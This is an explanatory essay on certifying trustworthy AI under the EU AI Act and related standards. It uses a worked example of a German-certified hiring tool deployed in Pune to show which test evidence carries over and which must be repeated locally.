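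The European Commission's *Article 10* requires the data for training and testing a high-risk system to be relevant to the intended purpose and sufficiently representative. The data must also take account, as far as the purpose requires, of what is particular to the "geographical, behavioural, contextual or functional setting" of use. The European Commission's *Article 42* presumes that a system meets this second requirement if it was trained and tested on data that reflect the setting.

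These articles fit what hospitals learned from the sepsis alarm, but they concern data, not results. A hiring program with data from Lyon can meet the requirement about the setting and still misjudge older applicants there. Only the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and bias, could catch that problem. The provider also defines the intended purpose. A company with data only on Bavarian office workers can declare that its program is meant for that group. This declaration is honest and makes the requirement easy to meet, but it won't help a restaurant in Sicily that buys the program without reading the instructions.

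Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt object that the Act uses acceptable risk as a stand-in for trustworthiness, which they consider too simple, and they doubt that it will bring public trust into line with what AI systems deserve. This matters for certificates because acceptable risk is usually a judgement about a whole population. A regulator might accept a credit model that wrongly refuses 3 per cent of good payers without noticing that nearly all the people it wrongly refuses are seasonal workers, who would have no reason to trust it. The Act does need some threshold, and no inspector could measure everything that makes a company deserve trust. But a buyer shouldn't assume that every applicant can rely on a system just because its risks are acceptable.

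### What the EU requires, and from when

Providers of most high-risk systems don't have to meet these requirements yet. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its rules for uses such as hiring and credit were due to apply from 2 August 2026. National Law Review reports that the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), explains that late technical standards and national assessment arrangements had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

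The standards matter because the Act's requirements are general. An engineer can't tell from the words "sufficiently representative" how many applicants to test. A harmonised standard fills in such details, and a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. The presumption applies only after the European Commission has reviewed the standard and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

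The first standard written to support the Act, EN 18286, came out in July 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 14 October as the date it takes legal effect. The standard covers a provider's quality management system, which is the set of procedures a company uses to maintain the quality of its work. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as part of a broader set and not specific to any sector. A company could use it to show that it has a procedure for choosing test data, but not that the data it chose for Lyon are suitable there.

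A company that advertises an "EU-certified" hiring tool has either assessed the tool itself or paid a private firm for a voluntary certificate. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, the provider of a hiring tool assesses its own compliance without a notified body, an outside organisation that a government has authorised to assess products. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider verifies its own quality management system, examines its own technical documentation, and checks its own design process and its plans for monitoring the system after sale. Among the sensitive uses that the Act lists, only biometric systems such as face recognition may need a notified body.

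An outside assessment can leave gaps too. For AI in products such as machinery and lifts, the Act borrows assessment procedures from older product laws. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) compared these procedures in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* and found that several do not require an audit of the quality management system. An assessor could examine a machine thoroughly without asking how its maker would learn about failures after selling it. The Act also treats the AI in such a product as high-risk only if the product's own law requires an outside assessment. Jacobs and colleagues, who work for Germany's accreditation body, object that this ignores the risks AI can add to a previously fairly safe product.

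### A system, an organisation or a single use

Two companies can both advertise certificates for "trustworthy AI" when the assessors have examined quite different things.

| What the assessor examined | What the certificate can show | What it leaves unproven |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system | One version passed certain tests on certain data | How it treats other people, and what its owner does about mistakes |
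| An organisation's management | The organisation has procedures for managing AI and follows them | Whether any of its systems works |
| One use of a system | The system, the staff and the appeals process worked in one place | Whether they would work at the next branch |

ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is the main international standard for managing AI. Its auditors check, for example, whether a company has assigned responsibilities, assessed risks and corrected problems. A company could do all this conscientiously and still sell a poor hiring tool, perhaps because nobody has found a better method. A small firm with an excellent tool but no paperwork would fail the audit. But unlike a test of a system, an audit of management gives evidence about how the company is likely to deal with problems that nobody has discovered yet.

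Even two management standards may not be interchangeable. Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* calls the European standard "home-grown". Europe's standards bodies wrote it because ISO/IEC 42001 did not fully match the AI Act. ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation set many of its own objectives for AI, while the Act addresses risks to other people's health, safety and rights.

A certificate covering one specific use would be the most informative for the people affected. Norland's two benefits agencies ran the same program but handled appeals very differently. An assessor who tested only the program, without following claimants through the appeals process, would have given both agencies the same certificate.

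Assessors also need different skills for these jobs. Someone who is good at auditing procedures may not notice that a test sample is too small. Accreditation bodies check the assessors. Jacobs and colleagues explain that accreditation bodies use one standard for assessors that audit management and another for those that certify products. For the AI Act's procedure with a notified body, Europe's accreditation bodies prefer the product standard, because the assessor has to examine the system's technical documentation as well as the company's procedures. A buyer can therefore ask which standard an assessor is accredited under to learn which job it has been checked for.

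### How certificates cross borders

Within the EU, a provider that has completed the assessment can sell its system in all 27 member states, which is one of the Act's main purposes. Tropmann-Frick and colleagues point out that the Act's legal basis is the EU's power to keep its internal market working, and that trustworthiness becomes a condition for taking part in that market. But a provider that tested its hiring tool only in Germany can also sell it in Portugal, even though the tests may not show how well it works there. The evidence for Portugal depends on whether the provider included the country in the intended purpose and found suitable data.

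The EU and other countries usually recognise each other's certificates through mutual recognition agreements. The European Commission's *Article 39* allows assessment bodies in another country to do the work of notified bodies if the EU has an agreement with that country, and *Recital 127* encourages the Commission to seek such agreements.

If India signed such an agreement with the EU, an assessor in Bengaluru could certify a face recognition system for sale in Europe, but would still apply European requirements and test the system on European faces. A European certificate would be valid in India only if India also accepted the EU's requirements in place of its own, which is a much larger concession. Providers of hiring tools assess themselves, so these tools would have no notified body's certificate to recognise.

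Mutual recognition works well for products that behave the same everywhere. India and Germany have the same mains voltage, so a kettle that is safe in Munich will be safe in Pune with a different plug. How a hiring tool behaves depends on who applies for the job, so a certificate issued for it in Germany may not be valid in India.

Governments also publish crosswalks, which are tables that match the requirements of one framework to those of another. In 2023 Singapore and NIST published one between NIST's framework and AI Verify, Singapore's framework and software for testing AI. A company that has worked through AI Verify can use the crosswalk to see which parts of NIST's framework it has covered, and reuse its documents.

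A crosswalk matches requirements across frameworks, but it doesn't make evidence from one place valid in another. If both frameworks require a check for unfair bias, a vendor that tested its program on 3,000 applicants in Singapore has met both requirements only for Singapore. An employer in Ohio still doesn't know how the program treats applicants in Ohio. Matched requirements can also differ in meaning. A table that matched "fairness" in Canadian documents with "fairness" in American ones would hide a difference that matters to applicants.

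### A hiring tool goes from Germany to India

An invented example shows how much of a certificate can still apply when a program is used in another country. A Munich company sells a program that reads applications for customer support jobs and shortlists applicants. A private German test house has certified version 4.2. It had recruiters judge which applicants were qualified in 2,000 applications from people in Germany, and found that the program shortlisted 90 per cent of the qualified applicants and 10 per cent of the unqualified ones, with similar rates for men and women. A private insurer in Pune now wants the program for its English-language call centre.

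Some of the evidence carries over. If the insurer runs version 4.2 with the same setup and settings, an application will get the same score in Pune as in Munich, and the tests of encryption and record-keeping will still apply. An audit of the Munich company's management also still applies, though the insurer should ask who will provide support when it is morning in India. The test house also hid instructions to the program in the text of applications, and the program did not follow them. This is good evidence that it won't follow hidden instructions in English or German, but weaker evidence for Marathi.

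Finding a fault in one place usually predicts a program's behaviour elsewhere better than finding none. If the German testers found that the program marks down anyone who has spent a year out of work, the insurer should expect the same in Pune. But if they found no problem with surnames, that may be because few applicants had surnames that could have revealed one.

The insurer has to repeat any test whose result depended on the applicants or the staff. Its recruiters judge 1,000 local applications and find 250 qualified applicants. The program again shortlists 10 per cent of the unqualified applicants, but it does worse on the qualified ones.

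| Qualified applicants | Number | Shortlisted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| From colleges common in the training data | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| From other colleges | 150 | 75 | 50% |
| All | 250 | 165 | 66% |

The German figure of 90 per cent was correct, but in Pune it holds only for applicants from familiar kinds of college. The insurer also compares results by caste, which the test house in Germany had no reason to do. Of the 50 qualified Dalit applicants, 40 went to the less familiar colleges, compared with 110 of the other 200. The program therefore shortlists 58 per cent of qualified Dalits and 68 per cent of the rest, even though it has no information about caste and treats everyone from the same kind of college alike.

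Human oversight also needs a new test, because the German trial only tested recruiters who had time to read the applications. They reviewed 40 in an eight-hour day, or one every twelve minutes, and corrected many of the program's mistakes. Recruiters in Pune would have 400 a day, or 72 seconds for each.

The insurer also has to decide which groups to compare, how large a gap to tolerate, whether to give rejected applicants a reason, and who will hear their complaints. No test can answer these questions, though Indian law settles some of them. A state-owned insurer, for example, would have to fit the program around caste quotas for public jobs. Not everything else is open to local choice. If nobody's interests should count for less because of the family they were born into, the insurer can choose how to close a caste gap, but it may not decide that the gap doesn't matter.

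One way to repair the program for India would be for the Munich company to remove college names from the data. That might help, but it would produce version 4.3, and the test house certified version 4.2. The repair would therefore weaken some of the evidence that had carried over.

### The case for independent certification

The insurer was lucky to have a certificate from an independent test house. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies which invest in safety and fairness have no reliable way to prove it, so the market doesn't reward them. The paper compares AI to the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers can't tell good products from bad ones and so pay less for all of them.

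Suppose half of all hiring tools are worth €100,000 to a buyer and half are worth €40,000, but buyers can't tell them apart, so they will pay about €70,000 for either. If a good tool costs €80,000 to supply, its makers will leave the market and only poor tools will remain. A certificate that cost €10,000 and went only to good tools would solve this, because buyers would pay €100,000 for a certified tool. But the certificate has to be hard for poor tools to get. If every maker applied and one in five poor tools passed, a certified tool would be worth €90,000 on average, which would only just cover a good maker's costs. A certificate may also be valid in one country but not in another. If tools' results in Germany don't predict their results in India, tools certified in Germany are worth no more to Indian buyers than uncertified ones.

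Publishing more information is not enough, according to Papakonstantinou and colleagues. A company that documents its system's weaknesses reveals them to competitors and to people who might sue, which puts it at a disadvantage to companies that keep quiet. Investors can't easily assess the risks themselves either. In a 2026 survey of 56 people who work in venture capital, 73 per cent thought that companies with better practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14 per cent rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

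Papakonstantinou and colleagues also scored ten existing instruments, including these four:

| Instrument | Impact | Measurement | Assurance | Life cycle | Market signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Partial | Strong | Partial | Strong | None |
| EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | Partial | Partial | Strong | Strong | Partial |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | None | Partial | Strong | Strong | None |
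| Digital Trust Label | Partial | Strong | Strong | Partial | Strong |

The Digital Trust Label, a Swiss certificate aimed at consumers, was the only one of the ten with a strong market signal. None of the ten requires evidence that a system benefits the people it serves, so a system could satisfy the first three in the table without measurably benefiting anyone. Some scores are debatable. The AI Act's "strong" score for assurance seems generous when providers of hiring tools assess themselves. Companies do advertise their ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, so a score of "none" for market signal is harsh.

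The proposed remedy is independent certification in tiers. The lowest tier would rest on evidence that many responsible companies already have, and higher tiers would require stronger evidence of good outcomes. Two precedents are LEED, which rates green buildings at four levels, and SOC 2, a voluntary auditing standard for data security that spread because large customers began to require it.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues answer three objections. One is that companies lack the means to measure all this. They reply that leading AI developers already test their models, keep logs and record incidents, so certifiers would mainly have to standardise and verify the results. This reply is somewhat at odds with their own complaint that most current tests examine models instead of what happens when people use them. It is also less convincing for a small vendor of hiring tools than for a leading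 laboratory.

Laws may be a more legitimate instrument than certification, and they set a minimum, but they arrive slowly, so certification can arguably work in the meantime. The postponement of the EU's rules supports this. In June 2026, Connecticut enacted a pilot programme for independent organisations that verify AI systems against goals set by the state. Papakonstantinou and colleagues concede that certification would achieve little if buyers cared more about price and convenience, so they want procurement rules, insurers and regulators to take certificates into account.

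The proposal has a bigger problem with context. Papakonstantinou and colleagues want assessors to examine systems in use, together with the staff and safeguards around them, but they also want buyers to be able to rank systems by the results. Such a ranking would partly reflect the organizations using the systems. If the eastern benefits agency's program ranked above the western agency's, a buyer might conclude that it was better software, even though the two programs are identical. The ranking could help a claimant who wanted to know how her agency compared with others, but an agency choosing software would need a comparison of several programs in the same setting.

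Measuring benefit makes this harder. Papakonstantinou and colleagues reasonably insist that the communities affected should help define what counts as a benefit. Villagers in one district might want a clinic's program to shorten the wait for a doctor, while those in another want it to find more cases of tuberculosis. Certificates become harder to compare as the certifier gives these answers more weight.

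### How people read a label

A detailed certificate is meant for professional buyers, but the public mostly sees a label. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023) reports 12 interviews and a survey of 302 people about labels that show an AI system has passed an audit. The labels increased people's trust in AI and their willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high. In the interviews, labels eased some concerns about privacy and data protection, but concerns about the system's performance were harder to address.

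So labels can affect trust, but this doesn't show that they help people trust the right systems. Like a polished interface, a label might raise trust in a poor hiring tool as much as in a good one. To find out, researchers could adapt the test that Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues proposed. They could show people in Pune a label that covers India and a label that covers only Germany, with the country in small print, and see whether the German label raised their trust less. If it didn't, the vendor could benefit from that label in India without making a false statement.

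People seem to want other safeguards besides outside checks. In KPMG's survey, more people chose laws on responsible use or human power to override a system than chose third-party assurance. Those answers are sensible, because a label does not help an applicant whom a hiring program has wrongly rejected, but a recruiter who can overrule the program does.

### General certificates and local ones

A general certificate is cheap for each buyer but leaves out most of what the insurer in Pune needed to know. A local certificate covers it, at a price. The number of people an assessor has to test depends on how precise the result must be. For 95 per cent confidence, the usual formula is:

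n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Here n is the number of people, p is the share the assessor expects to find, and d is the margin of error. To measure a shortlisting rate of about 90 per cent to within 3 percentage points, she needs about 385 qualified applicants. If she wants that precision for each of eight equally large groups, she needs 3,080. If one applicant in four is qualified, recruiters have to judge 12,320 applications. At five minutes each, that takes more than 1,000 hours for one type of job in one city.

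But a local test doesn't have to be so precise. With a margin of 6 points instead of 3, the assessor needs only a quarter as many applications, or about 260 hours' work. The smaller test could miss a rate that had fallen from 90 to 87 per cent, but it would easily have detected the 66 per cent in Pune, and ruling out a failure that serious may be enough for many buyers.

Dividing the work between a common core and local tests would save more. Assessors could check the software and the vendor's management once for everybody, and each buyer would pay only for tests with its own applicants and staff. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (Kowald, Scher and colleagues, 2024) finds that requirements such as robustness can rely on established measures, while requirements centred on people often call for legal and cultural judgement. Even an established measure can give a different result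 in each place, so a technical requirement does not automatically belong in the core. The most technical figure in the hiring example, the share of qualified applicants on the shortlist, was the one that fell from 90 to 66 per cent.

For the same reason, a requirement that holds everywhere may still need a local test. A diagnostic program's alarms must be better than chance in every country, but a clinic can't conclude from a German study that they are better than chance among its own patients. The common core should therefore contain the evidence that stays valid from place to place, rather than the requirements that everybody shares.

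Buyers could also share the results of local tests. If ten employers in different Indian cities found nearly the same error rates, an eleventh could run only a small check, but it would need a full test if their results ranged from 60 to 90 per cent. Vendors might resist publishing bad results, so a buyer could make publication a condition of the contract.

A certificate also needs a stated scope, such as "version 4.2, for shortlisting applications in German for customer support jobs in Germany, with a recruiter reviewing each rejection". "Trustworthy hiring AI" would be no use to the insurer. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin propose replacing the single verdict with a profile, limited to one domain and one version, that includes how well a system's confidence matches its accuracy and how easily users can sway it. A profile would help a hospital that needs accurate confidence and can tolerate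 dull prose, but it would be too complicated for a label on a job advertisement.

Finally, certificates expire. The European Commission's *Article 44* limits a notified body's certificate to four years for the sensitive uses that the Act lists and five years for AI in regulated products, though the provider can apply for an extension. The notified body can suspend or withdraw a certificate earlier if the system no longer meets the requirements. Four years is a long time in AI; a four-year certificate issued when ChatGPT came out would have been valid until the end of November 2026.

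Article 43 requires a new assessment after any substantial modification, even if the certificate has not expired. A greater danger is that the world changes while the program stays the same. For example, many applicants now write their applications with a chatbot, and a program trained on older applications might evaluate them poorly. Regular checks would reveal this much sooner than a reassessment when the certificate expires.

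The insurer could ask a recruiter to read 100 randomly chosen rejections every month. About four would be from qualified applicants if the program were working as well as it did in Germany, and about eleven at the rate in the first Pune test. If the count rose to eleven and stayed there, the insurer should stop using the program until somebody found out why, even if the certificate had three years left to run.
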